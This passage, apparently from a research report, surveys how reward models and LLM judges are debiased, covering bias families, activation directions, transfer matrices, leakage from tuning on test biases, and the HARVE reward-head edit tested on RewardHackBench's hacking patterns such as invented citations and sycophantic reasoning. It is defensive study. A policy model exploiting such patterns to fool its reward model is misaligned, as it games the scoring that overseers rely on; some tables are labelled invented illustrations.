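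Biases with similar definitions can respond differently to debiasing. The bias detector tested in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* helped with authority but not with confidence, the counterpart of assertiveness. If the two biases were nearly the same, it should have helped with both or neither. The detector's training included bandwagon bias, and a citation may have more in common with a claim about majority opinion than with a confident tone.

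### Grouping biases by description

The simplest way to sort biases into families is to read their definitions and group similar ones. This takes little effort, and researchers can do it before training anything, so the results can't influence the grouping.

Deciding whether two biases belong to the same family leaves a lot to judgement. Zhou and colleagues put seven of their 12 bias types, from length to sycophancy, in a group called superficial quality. If each group were a family, there would be only two to withhold when testing a reward model, superficial quality and diversity. Treating each type as a family would give nine, but some would be near-copies of each other.

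The names of two biases may also not make clear that they favor opposite things. Vagueness bias, one of five biases that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied, is a preference for many broad claims over a few specific ones. This is nearly the opposite of concreteness bias in JudgeBiasBench, but reward models can apparently have both. The four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred the vaguer version about 61% of the time. Zhou and colleagues tested one of the same four, and it reversed 18.3% of its correct choices when spurious details were added to the wrong answer. Training a reward model to value specifics might reduce vagueness bias while making concreteness bias worse.

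One name can cover two different behaviours. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added notes about other reviewers' opinions to answers that language models scored from 1 to 10. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, a note that most reviewers found the answer unhelpful lowered the score by 1.56 points on average. A note that most found it helpful also lowered the score, by about 0.46. Training this judge not to raise scores when most reviewers approve would therefore correct a behaviour the judge doesn't show.

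### Correlation in natural responses

Another approach is to label the features in a large set of ordinary responses and see which ones occur together. If confident answers usually cite sources, the preference data contain few examples that would teach a reward model to treat the two features differently, which is a reason to put them in one family.

Reading example answers can reveal overlaps between biases that their definitions don't mention. In the example Bharadwaj and colleagues give of vagueness bias, the specific answer is in prose, while the vague one is divided into labelled items such as "Data Utilization" and "Ongoing Challenges". The language model that made the answer vaguer also gave it more structure. When structure was the bias being tested, the reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, so some of the measured vagueness bias could be structure bias.

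Researchers can control for overlaps they know about. For every bias type except length, Zhou and colleagues used only pairs in which the rejected response was at most twice as long as the chosen one. However, they applied this limit before rewriting the responses, and adding a citation makes a response longer.

Correlation between two features is weaker evidence that the biases toward them share a mechanism. Long answers contain more lists, but a reward model could give lists higher scores while length has no effect. The correlations also change with the dataset, since confidence and citations probably appear together more often in encyclopedia-style answers than in casual chat.

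Two biases can correlate across reward models without being similar, because some models are less biased overall. In the JudgeBiasBench results, the reward models more easily swayed by assertive wording are also more easily swayed by citations, with a correlation of .83. But the correlation between assertiveness and beauty is even higher, at .96, and hardly anyone would call those near-copies. Two of the seven reward models come from a newer series trained on larger and better-curated data, and they are less biased on almost every type, which alone is enough to make most of the biases rise and fall together.

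### Directions in a model's activations

A third option is to look inside the model. At each layer, a language model represents its input as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, used these to compare seven of the biases from the suite that Chua and colleagues introduced. They studied five language models answering multiple-choice questions without step-by-step reasoning. For each bias, they averaged the activations $h$ in cases where the model gave in to the cue and in cases where it resisted. The difference between the averages is a direction, and the cosine measures how closely two directions line up:

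$$d = \overline{h}_{\text{gave in}} - \overline{h}_{\text{resisted}}, \qquad \cos(d_1, d_2) = \frac{d_1 \cdot d_2}{\lVert d_1\rVert\,\lVert d_2\rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means they point in opposing ways.

Suggested Answer, Distractor Fact, Wrong Few-Shot and Squares formed a tight group in Qwen 2.5 7B, with cosines between .72 and .85. Looking for features that occur together would miss this group, since users who suggest an answer rarely also mark options with black squares. The group was much weaker in Gemma and Mistral, and it did not stand out in Llama or OLMo. A family identified from one model's activations may therefore not exist in another.

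Biases that fit the same natural description can also have dissimilar directions. Suggested Answer and Post Hoc both anchor the model to an option, Suggested Answer through the user's opinion and Post Hoc through what appears to be the model's own earlier answer. The cosine between their directions ranged from −.25 in Llama to .40 in Gemma, and in four of the five models it was no higher than the average for two different biases.

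The Qwen group matches the earlier training results surprisingly well. When Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 against Suggested Answer, the other three biases in the group kept between .29 and .42 of their original size. The three biases that Gupta and colleagues studied but that fall outside the group kept between .73 and .89. Choosing three of the six at random would reproduce that split one time in 20. The match depends on the corrected order of the Argument and Distractor Fact rows, and it would be more convincing if the activations and the training results came from the same model.

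Similar directions are not necessary for a correction to carry over, however. Gupta and colleagues subtracted each bias's direction from the activations and counted how many of the biased answers became correct:

| Direction subtracted | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| The bias's own | 29.2% | 18.5% |
| Another bias's | 21.9% | 13.3% |
| Random | 0.8% | 4.4% |

In both models, correcting a bias with another bias's direction worked about three-quarters as well as using its own, even though the four biases formed a group only in Qwen. From the cosines alone, one would have expected much less transfer in Llama. The experiment used whichever strength corrected the most biased answers, without limiting how many correct answers it made wrong, so some of the shared effect could come from a cruder change than repairing the bias.

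Xu and colleagues ran a similar test on language models that act as judges. They shifted a judge's activations along the direction for one bias to reproduce its effect on scores, then swapped in the direction for a different bias. The mismatched direction had an effect 2 to 2.5 times weaker than the matching one, but 2.8 to 4.5 times stronger than a random one. The biases therefore partly overlap, so any division into families has to separate some biases that overlap.

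For reward models, the closest evidence comes from Fein and colleagues, who divide biases by whether a simple correction removes them. Their probes are again differences between averages, scaled to length 1. Removing a probe $p$ from the activations $h$ gives:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The biases that this correction reduces are length, uncertainty and position. Before the correction, opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points across five reward models. Afterwards, the penalty in each model was between −3.6 and 1.8 points. The length correction also worked well, but position bias shrank in some models and barely changed in others.

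The correction worked poorly on sycophancy and on model style, which is a tendency to score text higher or lower because it resembles the output of a particular language model. Sycophancy is hard to correct because agreeing with the user is sometimes right. In one reward model on one benchmark, the correction lowered agreement with users' wrong suggestions only from 55.4% to 52.4%, but it lowered agreement with correct suggestions, on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, from 78.0% to 19.6%. Fein and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell harmful agreement from helpful agreement using the activations. These scored between 0.49 and 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the classifiers for length reached 1.00 in two models.

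This division sorts biases by how they respond to one kind of correction, not by family. Length and uncertainty can both be corrected, but each needs its own direction, and Fein and colleagues did not measure whether removing one reduces the other. The division is still useful for choosing which biases to withhold. A method that passes a test on length, uncertainty and position may have handled only the easy biases, so a good test should also include one like sycophancy. Fein and colleagues suggest that such biases resist correction because spurious features correlate with real quality and with each other, so correcting one can push a model towards another.

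### The transfer matrix

The most direct approach is to train against each bias alone and measure all of them. If $M_i$ is the reward model after training against bias $i$, and $M_0$ is the original, each cell of the matrix holds the share of bias $j$ that training on bias $i$ removed:

$$T_{ij} = 1 - \frac{|B_j(M_i)|}{|B_j(M_0)|}$$

The diagonal gives the results on tuned biases, and dividing any other cell by the diagonal cell in its row gives a transfer ratio. These numbers are invented:

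| Trained on | Assertiveness | Authority | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 80% | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| Authority | 30% | 75% | 0% | 5% |
| Length | 5% | 20% | 85% | −15% |
| Sycophancy | 15% | 5% | 0% | 60% |

Assertiveness and authority seem to belong to the same family, but transfer between them is uneven, with a ratio of .63 from assertiveness to authority and .40 from authority to assertiveness. Cosine similarity can't show this difference because it is the same in both directions. The matrix can also show when training on one bias makes another worse, as with the −15% for sycophancy after training on length.

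A matrix for nine types takes nine training runs, plus repeats and controls. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models separately against each of their five features, using new pairs in which the rejected response had the feature. The rate at which the models preferred the biased version fell by 29.8 points for vagueness, 25.8 for jargon, 15.2 for length, 10.0 for structure and 7.9 for sycophancy. They tested each fine-tuned model only on the bias it was trained against, so they have the diagonal of a five-by-five matrix but not the other 20 cells.

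They also trained on length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 new examples of each. Preference for the biased version fell by about 15 points for length, 24 for jargon and 22 for vagueness. For length and jargon, these drops are nearly as large as those from separate training, which used more examples of each. Training on each bias may have helped reduce the others, or 500 examples of each may have been enough. The missing cells would help distinguish these explanations.

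The cells are reliable only if the underlying measurements are. *Judging the Judges* (2026) examines how prompts designed to reduce one bias in a language model judge affect its other biases. An earlier version of the analysis did not separate a response's length from its place in the prompt, which inflated the verbosity figures. After the correction, remedies for one bias had smaller and less consistent effects on others. Presenting the responses in both orders, a remedy for position bias, changed style bias by at most 0.06 and verbosity bias by at most 0.16.

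More seriously, if researchers use the matrix to put two biases in the same family whenever training on one reduces the other, they remove most of the cases in which their method transfers between families before they test for transfer. In the invented matrix, the 12 cells off the diagonal average 11%. If assertiveness and authority become one family, the ten cells between families average 5%, even though the method has not changed. A stricter threshold for separate families would lower the average again.

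Researchers can reduce this circularity by defining the families from a different method's matrix, such as one for plain fine-tuning on counterexamples, before testing the new method. They should use the same reward model for both, since the groups in Gupta and colleagues' work varied so much between models. Some circularity remains if the two methods work in similar ways. It is therefore better to publish the whole matrix than a single average over families, so that readers can group the biases differently and see how the result changes.

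### Bias-aware training on the benchmark's own types

Zhou and colleagues also propose a debiasing method, bias-aware training, and test it on JudgeBiasBench. The training examples come from a different preference dataset than the test examples, and GPT-4o rather than Gemini writes the wrong answers that display a chosen feature. But the types of bias come from the same taxonomy as the test, and the researchers withheld none of them, so every bias in the test is a tuned bias in the terms used here.

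For reward models, the method combines these examples with a contrastive loss, which trains the model to score the chosen response above both the original rejected response and the new biased one. The table shows the results for reward models built on Qwen2.5 7B.

| Training | Accuracy before injection | Accuracy after injection | BSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise loss, ordinary data | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% |
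| Pairwise loss, with OffsetBias data | 77.4% | 60.9% | 29.6% |
| Pairwise loss, with bias-aware data | 75.9% | 77.7% | 14.4% |
| Contrastive loss, ordinary data | 74.3% | 58.4% | 30.4% |
| Contrastive loss, with bias-aware data | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the data. With the loss unchanged, the bias-aware examples lowered BSR by 18.9 points, while OffsetBias, an older dataset of wrong answers with superficial appeal, lowered it by 3.7. OffsetBias was not built from this taxonomy, so the gap is a rough estimate of how much it helps to train on the bias types in the test. It is not a proper transfer ratio, because the datasets differ in other ways and OffsetBias was designed with some of the same biases in mind, including concreteness.

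Every model trained without the bias-aware data became less accurate when the biases were injected, as expected. The models trained with that data became more accurate, rising from 75.5% to 80.5% with the full method. If they had only learned to ignore the injected features, their accuracy should have stayed about the same. In the seven superficial-quality types, the feature is always in the worse response, in both training and testing. A reward model could therefore do well by marking down any answer with a citation or a confident tone, including correct ones.

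The results on gender and race could show whether this happened. In training, the identity statement appears in the worse response, but in the benchmark it appears in the better one. A reward model that had learned to penalise such statements would do worse on those two types, while one that had learned to ignore them would improve. Zhou and colleagues report the trained models' results only as an average over all the types, so readers can't tell which happened.

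## Tuning a debiasing method on the bias it is tested on

Model selection leakage is the use of results on the test bias to choose a method's settings. Researchers working on image and text classifiers encountered it before the current work on reward models, and some measured it.

### An entropy penalty chosen on the test set

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, trained models to avoid biases known in advance. One of their tests, VQA-CP, consists of questions about images, and the typical answers differ between the training and test sets. For questions that start with "What sport", the most common answer is tennis in the training set and skiing in the test set. A model that guesses from the wording of the question therefore does badly.

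Their method first trains a simple model that sees only the type of question. It then trains the main model in combination with the simple one:

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\log p + g(x)\,\log b\big)$$

Here $p$ is the main model's prediction, $b$ is the simple model's, and $g(x)$ is a learned weight on the simple model. Since the simple model already supplies the typical answers, the main model gains little by learning them. At test time, the main model is used alone. However, training can push $g(x)$ to zero, and then the main model learns the bias. One version of the method prevents this with an entropy penalty that forces the simple model to contribute, but someone has to choose the penalty's strength.

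Clark and colleagues would have preferred to choose it on a development set with a related but different shift, but none of their datasets had one. They followed earlier papers in choosing it on the test set, and called this "an important caveat".

| Test | No debiasing | Method without penalty | Method with test-tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP | 39.18 | 48.69 | 52.05 |
| Adversarial SQuAD (a misleading sentence added to the text) | 42.54 | 42.25 | 51.84 |
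| TriviaQA-CP (no questions about places in training) | 41.23 | 41.15 | 47.77 |

On VQA-CP, about three-quarters of the gain came without the penalty, but on the other two tests the whole gain depended on it. The best penalty strength ranged from 0.005 on synthetic data to 2.0 on Adversarial SQuAD, so a developer could not safely have copied a value from another dataset. The results show that a good setting exists for each test, but not that anyone could have found it without the test data.

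### Choosing the same settings in different ways

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) measures how much the choice of data used to select a method's settings matters. It trains image classifiers on several domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and tests them on a new one. For each method, it tries 20 random settings and selects the best one in three ways.

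The most striking results are for Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label differently in each domain. The table compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method meant to ignore relationships that change between domains.

| Data used to choose settings | Ordinary training | IRM | Advantage of IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | +11.7 |
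| Fresh examples from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | −0.2 |
| Each training domain, withheld in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | +2.1 |

IRM has a large advantage only when its settings are chosen using the test domain. Luck can't explain this advantage, because the standard errors in the first row are 0.3 points or less. The researchers also chose settings on one part of the test domain's images and measured accuracy on another, so the chosen settings did suit that domain. Similarly, fresh prompts would not remove the leakage from a reward model test if the team had chosen the debiasing method's settings on the same bias.

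Colored MNIST is an extreme case. Averaged over all seven datasets, choosing on the test domain raised accuracy by about 2 points.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, varied the selection data more gradually. One of their tasks was to tell from a photograph whether a celebrity has blond hair, when blond men made up only 0.86% of the training images. They trained nine models per method, with different learning rates and weight decays, and scored each on validation data with

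$$\mathrm{Acc}(\alpha) = \frac{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}\,\mathrm{Acc}_g}{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}}$$

where $p_g$ is the share of images in group $g$. With $\alpha = 1$, this is ordinary accuracy, and blond men hardly count. With $\alpha = 0$, each of the four combinations of hair colour and gender counts for a quarter. Negative values favour the rare groups, and values above 1 exaggerate the common ones.

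Shrestha and colleagues chose the best settings for each of seven values of $\alpha$ from −1 to 2. For three of the methods, accuracy on blond men varied widely with $\alpha$. The two steadiest methods were no better than ordinary training. The researchers also failed to reproduce the published results of Learning from Failure (LfF), which gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased second model gets wrong. With the published value of its main setting, 0.7, LfF reached 86% on the rarest group but did poorly on the others. A value of 0.1 gave the best balanced accuracy on the test set.

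Another of their experiments comes close to a test on held-out biases. They made digit images with seven misleading features, such as background colour and texture, each of which matched the digit 70% of the time. Five of the methods need labels for the bias, and in each run they were given labels for only one feature. Three of the five relied less on the labelled feature but still relied heavily on the other six. All five had lower balanced accuracy (27.2% to 40.6%) than ordinary training (42.0%). The researchers chose the settings by balanced accuracy on validation data, so the six unlabelled features may still have influenced that choice.

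### Why ordinary validation accuracy favours the bias

A team that wants to avoid tuning on the test bias might choose settings by accuracy on ordinary validation data, which for a reward model means preference pairs held out from training. These pairs come from the same annotators and kinds of responses as the training pairs, so they contain the same imbalances.

Suppose that the longer response won in 700 of 1,000 validation pairs. With invented results for two reward models:

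| Reward model | Correct when the longer response won | Correct when the shorter response won | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| With length bias | 85% | 50% | 74.5% |
| Without length bias | 70% | 70% | 70.0% |

Choosing the model with the highest validation accuracy would mean choosing the biased one, which scores 4.5 points higher. In JudgeBiasBench, Zhou and colleagues' bias-aware data more than halved a reward model's sensitivity to bias but lowered its accuracy on ordinary pairs from 77.0% to 75.9%, so this rule would have rejected the better model there too. On SQuAD, it would also have rejected the entropy penalty, which added 9 points on the adversarial questions but lost almost 5 on the ordinary ones.

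Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, found that stopping training when validation accuracy drops can also end the run just as a network is unlearning a bias. They followed a network as it learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds in the Waterbirds dataset, where most waterbirds appear in front of water. The network learned early to rely on the background. Later, its accuracy on birds with unusual backgrounds rose, but its accuracy on the common combinations fell for a while, and so did its overall accuracy.

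### The Price of Unawareness

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call the cost of choosing settings without information about the bias the Price of Unawareness:

$$\text{PoU} = \frac{\text{best worst-group test accuracy among all settings}}{\text{worst-group test accuracy of the setting with the best validation accuracy}}$$

Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst, such as waterbirds on land. The ratio here is the highest worst-group accuracy a method could have reached, divided by what it reaches when its settings are chosen by validation accuracy. A ratio of 1 means that choosing this way loses no accuracy, and a ratio of 2 means that it loses half. If a paper reports the best test result but its readers have to choose settings by validation accuracy, the paper overstates the accuracy they will get by this factor.

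The table shows the results on Waterbirds. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first model briefly and then gives extra weight to the examples it got wrong. MaskTune hides the parts of the image that the first model relied on.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy, setting chosen by validation accuracy | Average over all settings | Price of Unawareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 44.9% | 27.2% | 1.03 |
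| LfF | 51.1% | 51.7% | 1.32 |
| JTT | 44.5% | 49.6% | 1.36 |
| MaskTune | 35.7% | 46.8% | 1.53 |

JTT's best setting would have reached about 60%, but the one chosen by validation accuracy did no better than ordinary training. For all three debiasing methods, a randomly chosen setting would on average have done at least as well as the one chosen by validation accuracy.

The highest ratio in the study was 5.26, for LfF on a task with coloured digits. But LfF's average worst-group accuracy on that task was only 2.7%, and a ratio between such small numbers can be large without meaning much.

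The paper's own method, TAB, has no settings beyond those of ordinary training, so its price is 1 by definition. It reached 55.9% on Waterbirds, better than any of the other methods when their settings were chosen using validation accuracy. But TAB still depends on design decisions. For example, it sorts the training examples of each class into two clusters, and its designers could have picked another number.

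### The best of 20 useless settings

Choosing on the test bias raises the reported result even when none of the settings has any effect. Suppose a team tries 20 such settings and measures the withheld bias for each, with a random error of 2 points (one standard deviation). This is roughly the sampling error of a percentage near 70 measured on 500 pairs. The average measured improvement is zero, but the team reports the largest:

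$$\mathbb{E}[\text{largest of } n] = \sigma\, m_n, \qquad 2 \times 1.87 \approx 3.7 \text{ points for } n = 20$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error and $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Settings tried | Expected best "improvement" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |
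| 50 | 4.5 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |

With 20 settings, there is a 97% chance that at least one appears to reduce the bias by 2 points or more. If the method also lowers its tuned bias by 20 points, the team would report a transfer ratio of about 0.19 when the true value is zero.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. But all the settings are tested on the same pairs, so they share part of the error, and that part doesn't affect which setting scores highest. If the errors have correlation $\rho$, the expected maximum is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.75, it falls from 3.7 to 1.9 points. Using four times as many test pairs would halve it again. More pairs would not help in cases like Colored MNIST, where the chosen setting really does suit the test but would not suit a different one.

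The same arithmetic applies to the Price of Unawareness, because its numerator is the best of several test results. With 20 equally good settings, a true worst-group accuracy of 45% and independent errors of 2 points, its expected value is about 1.08. A value slightly above 1 is therefore weak evidence that selecting by validation accuracy led to a worse setting.

### Less visible ways to use the test bias

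A team can avoid an explicit search over settings and still tune on the test bias. Early stopping is an easy way to do so, because every saved version of a model is another candidate. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias*, point out that earlier papers on unknown biases reported the best result over all epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. They give both the best and the last epoch for a version of the hair-colour task, with 100 epochs of training:

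| Method | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.4% | 71.0% |
| LfF | 84.4% | 61.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues' method | 89.5% | 87.4% |

LfF is 7 points better than ordinary training at the best epoch and 10 points worse at the last. Zhao and colleagues describe some of the best-epoch results as "excessively optimistic". The last epoch may be too harsh a test, since a developer could find another reason to stop training earlier, but that reason would have to come from data without the test bias.

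Researchers can also use knowledge of the test when they design a method. For Adversarial SQuAD, Clark and colleagues built a simple model that matched words between the question and the text. They then made a second version that skipped pronouns and numbers, because the misleading sentences in the test never repeat the question's pronouns or numbers. This raised the score from 48.3 to 51.8, and they acknowledge that the second version is closer to how the test was made.

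Changes to the training data can have the same effect. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz rule out adding rotated digits to the training set when the test is on digits at new angles. For reward models, the prompt that tells a language model how to rewrite responses is just as easy to adjust. A team that edits this prompt until the compliment bias falls has tuned on compliments, even if the prompt never mentions them.

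The range of settings searched can also leak information about the test. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that researchers could use test results to choose this range, then select a setting within it without looking at those results again. They also found signs that the starting network affects the results. Many image classifiers start from a network trained on labelled photographs, some of which closely resemble the test images. When Yu and colleagues changed the starting network and tested on more domains at once, one method fell from third to eighth place out of ten. Similarly, a reward model starts from an existing language model, whose developers may already have trained it against flattery or padding.

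Failed variants that a team leaves out of its paper also count as candidates. If a team tries four designs with five settings each and describes only the winning design, it appears to have chosen from five candidates, but it chose from 20, so the expected gain from luck is 3.7 points instead of 2.3.

Each team may run its method on a public benchmark only once, but later teams build on whatever scored well, so the field as a whole is selecting methods by their test scores. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists repeated queries to the same test set among the ways that test information can reach a model without passing through its training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes this kind of optimisation from the leaking of test examples into training data, and reports that such leaks have become more common. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) raises the possibility that test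 examples have leaked from reward model benchmarks, including the widely used RewardBench and RM-Bench. Removing leaked examples would not undo the effect of tuning, and none of these three works measures how much tuning on a test bias inflates a reward model's results.

Some recent work does hold out part of the test when choosing settings. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used professional-domain patterns to choose the strength of its edit to a reward model and kept the general-purpose patterns for the final test.

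### Nested leave-one-bias-out

The remedy is to choose settings by how well they transfer to biases that are withheld from training but are not the final test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's selection on withheld training domains is the model for this. Combined with leave-one-bias-out, it gives a nested procedure. For six families of biases and ten settings:

1. Write down the families, the ten settings and the rule for choosing between them. The settings should include anything the team might otherwise adjust by hand, such as the stopping point or the rewriting prompt.
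2. Withhold one family, called the outer family, and don't look at its results.
3. Withhold one of the other five as well, called the inner family. Debias on the remaining four with each of the ten settings, and measure the inner family each time.
4. Repeat step 3 with each of the five as the inner family, and average the five results for each setting.
5. Choose the setting that leaves the least inner bias, among those that cost no more than, say, one point of accuracy on ordinary preference pairs. Without this limit, a reward model that gives every response the same score would win.
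6. Debias on all five families with the chosen setting, and measure the outer family once.
7. Start again from step 2 with the next outer family, until all six have had a turn.

Each of the six outer families needs 5 × 10 inner runs and one final run, for a total of 306. Nearly half of these are duplicates, because withholding length and then sycophancy leaves the same four families for training as withholding them in the reverse order. There are only 15 pairs of families, so 15 × 10 = 150 inner runs and 6 final runs are enough, for a total of 156. With three repeats of each final run and a matching control for each repeat, the total is 186.

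When runs are reused, every family's inner results exist before the final tests begin. A script should therefore make the selection, so that nobody is tempted to look at the outer family's results. If the team changes the method after seeing the final results, the method has been tuned on all six families, and the next version must be tested on new ones.

### Cheaper designs

The full procedure is expensive for large reward models, but several shorter versions still keep the outer family out of the choice.

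| Design | Debiasing runs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fix one setting in advance | 6 | The setting may be poor |
| Choose on fresh examples of the five training families | 60 | Favours settings that suit the trained biases |
| Reserve one family for selection only | 50 | Gives five results, all chosen on the same family |
| Put the families in pairs and choose for each on its partner | 36 | Each choice depends on one family |
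| Full nested procedure | 156 | Cost |

Choosing the setting on the training bias families is closest to common practice. But the setting that most reduces the trained biases doesn't always transfer best to the withheld ones, as Imran and colleagues' results for GPT-OSS showed.

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) uses a reserved environment of this kind, whose data are used only to choose settings. For reward models, the team would rotate the other five families through the final test. In the paired design, the team withholds both families in a pair, trains with all ten settings on the other four, and uses each withheld family to choose the setting for the other. That takes 30 runs for the three pairs, plus 6 final runs.

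Teams can also train fewer models by repeating only the best setting instead of the whole search. The standard procedure in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's test suite runs the whole search of 20 settings three times, which means training 60 models. Yu and colleagues searched ten settings once and then repeated only the best one two more times, for a total of 12 models.

Another option is to run the search on a small reward model and only the final six runs on a large one. This assumes that good settings carry over between models. Clark and colleagues' results slightly support that assumption. On one test they chose the same penalty strength, 0.03, for two very different networks, although the best strength varied 400-fold across datasets.

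A team that can't avoid choosing settings on the test biases can reduce the leakage by choosing one setting for several biases together. Yu and colleagues measured leakage as the accuracy gained by choosing on the test domains instead of on ordinary validation data. The gain was 0.07 to 1.26 points when they chose a setting for one test domain at a time, and 35% to 79% smaller when the same setting had to serve three domains. People who run a public benchmark can limit the number of submissions or, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest, add random noise to the scores they return.

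Nested selection can also choose poor settings. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments, ordinary training averaged 63.8% accuracy when they chose settings on withheld training domains, and 67.0% when they chose them on fresh examples from all the training domains. Most of the difference came from Colored MNIST, which has only three domains, so each inner run trained on a single domain. With six bias families, each inner run would train on four, which should make the choice more reliable, though it probably won't find the best setting every time.

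Reporting the result of choosing settings on the test bias is also useful, if it is clearly labelled. Suppose nested selection removes 15% of the withheld bias and choosing on the test bias removes 40%. A developer facing a new bias should expect a result closer to 15%, but researchers could still learn from the 40% that the method might do better with a better way to choose its settings.

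## Editing reward models against chosen hacking patterns

HARVE, released in June 2026, edits a finished reward model instead of retraining it. For each of eight reward models, it builds the edit from examples of the hacking patterns that fooled that model most often, then tests the edit on both those patterns and the others. The results make it possible to work out how much of the improvement reached patterns the edit did not target.

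### The 13 patterns in RewardHackBench

The same researchers built the benchmark, RewardHackBench. It has 1,203 pairs, each with a correct "gold" response and a "hacked" response that looks just as good but contains a flaw. The metric is the gold-preference rate, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the gold response higher, which would be 50% with random guessing.

| Category | Pattern | What is wrong with the hacked response | Pairs |
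|---|---|---|---|
| Surface mimicry | Made-up sources | It cites court cases that don't exist | 89 |
| | Legalese padding | It has the same content in heavier legal language | 99 |
| | Citation inflation | It adds citations that don't support the point | 96 |
| Broken reasoning | Missing elements | It omits one part of a legal test | 100 |
| | Burden inversion | It puts the burden of proof on the wrong party | 100 |
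| Sycophancy | User-aligned reasoning | It bends the reasoning towards what the user wants | 100 |
| | Safety disclaimers | It has disclaimers in place of an answer | 100 |
| | Hedge stripping | It drops words like "likely" and sounds certain | 100 |
| Off-topic | Neighbor drift | It answers a similar but different prompt | 134 |
| | Instruction drift | It follows an altered instruction | 92 |
| Style over substance | Confident errors | It is fluent and wrong | 47 |
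| | Subtle errors | It has real flaws under a polished surface | 100 |
| | Crafted distractors | It is engaging but ignores the instruction | 46 |

The first eight patterns, called professional-domain patterns, are all about law. The other five are general-purpose and come from an older benchmark, LLMBar. In the legal pairs, the two responses are nearly the same length on average, so a simple preference for long answers can't explain most of the failures.

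Not every pair isolates its hacking pattern, though. In the published example, a tenant asks about withholding rent. The hacked response cites an invented case, but it also omits the gold response's advice to file a court response on time. A reward model could therefore prefer the gold response even if the fake citation had no effect on its score. Some patterns are also closer to mistakes in judging than to biases. A reward model that prefers an answer omitting part of a legal test may lack the relevant legal knowledge.

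### How the edit works

The last step in the reward models that HARVE can edit is very simple. The network turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers $h$, between 1,024 and 6,144 of them in the eight models, and the score is a weighted sum of those numbers. The list of weights, $w$, is the reward head. HARVE changes $w$ and nothing else:

1. Run the reward model on the 157 training pairs, all from the legal patterns, and find the three or four patterns with the lowest gold-preference rates. These are the targets for that model.
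2. Within each target pattern, keep only the pairs that fooled the model.
3. Subtract the gold response's activations from the hacked response's, and average the differences. This gives one direction per target pattern.
4. Remove the part of $w$ that lies along those directions.

For a single direction $v$, scaled to length 1, and for several directions together, the edits are

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha\,(w\cdot v)\,v, \qquad w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha\,VV^{\top}w$$

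where the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the target directions. The number $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit.

Suppose there are only two activations, and the reward head is $w = (3, 2)$. A gold response has activations $(3, 1)$ and scores 11, while a hacked response has activations $(2, 3)$ and scores 12. Subtracting the gold activations from the hacked ones gives $(-1, 2)$, and the part of $w$ along that direction is $(-0.2, 0.4)$.

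| Strength | Edited reward head | Gold score | Hacked score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 2) | 11 | 12 |
| 1 | (3.2, 1.6) | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| 1.5 | (3.3, 1.4) | 11.3 | 10.8 |
| 2 | (3.4, 1.2) | 11.4 | 10.4 |

At a strength of 1, the edit removes the whole component, and the two responses tie. The gold response wins this pair only at strengths above 1, where the reward model penalises what it used to reward. The strength search for HARVE ran from 0 to 3.

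In the same example, suppose a different hack changes the activations by $(0.2, 0.1)$, which is perpendicular to $(-1, 2)$. The original reward head scores the hacked response 0.8 higher than the other response, and every edited head in the table gives exactly the same difference. The edit transfers only to patterns whose directions overlap with the ones it removes, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are usually close to perpendicular.

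Step 2 matters because it changes how the directions line up with the reward head. With all the training pairs, the average cosine between the directions and the head was −0.05, so on average the head already slightly penalized the hacked responses and there was nothing to remove. With only the fooled pairs, it was +0.24. However, using only these pairs means that some directions are based on very little data. In four of the 31 combinations of model and target pattern, only three training pairs had fooled the model.

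When the score is a weighted sum, editing the reward head is equivalent to removing a probe $p$ from the final activations, as Fein and colleagues did:

$$w\cdot\big(h - \alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p\big) = \big(w - \alpha\,(w\cdot p)\,p\big)\cdot h$$

The directions come from different sources. Each of their probes targets one known feature, while HARVE derives its directions from whatever separated the hacked and gold responses in the pairs the model ranked wrongly.

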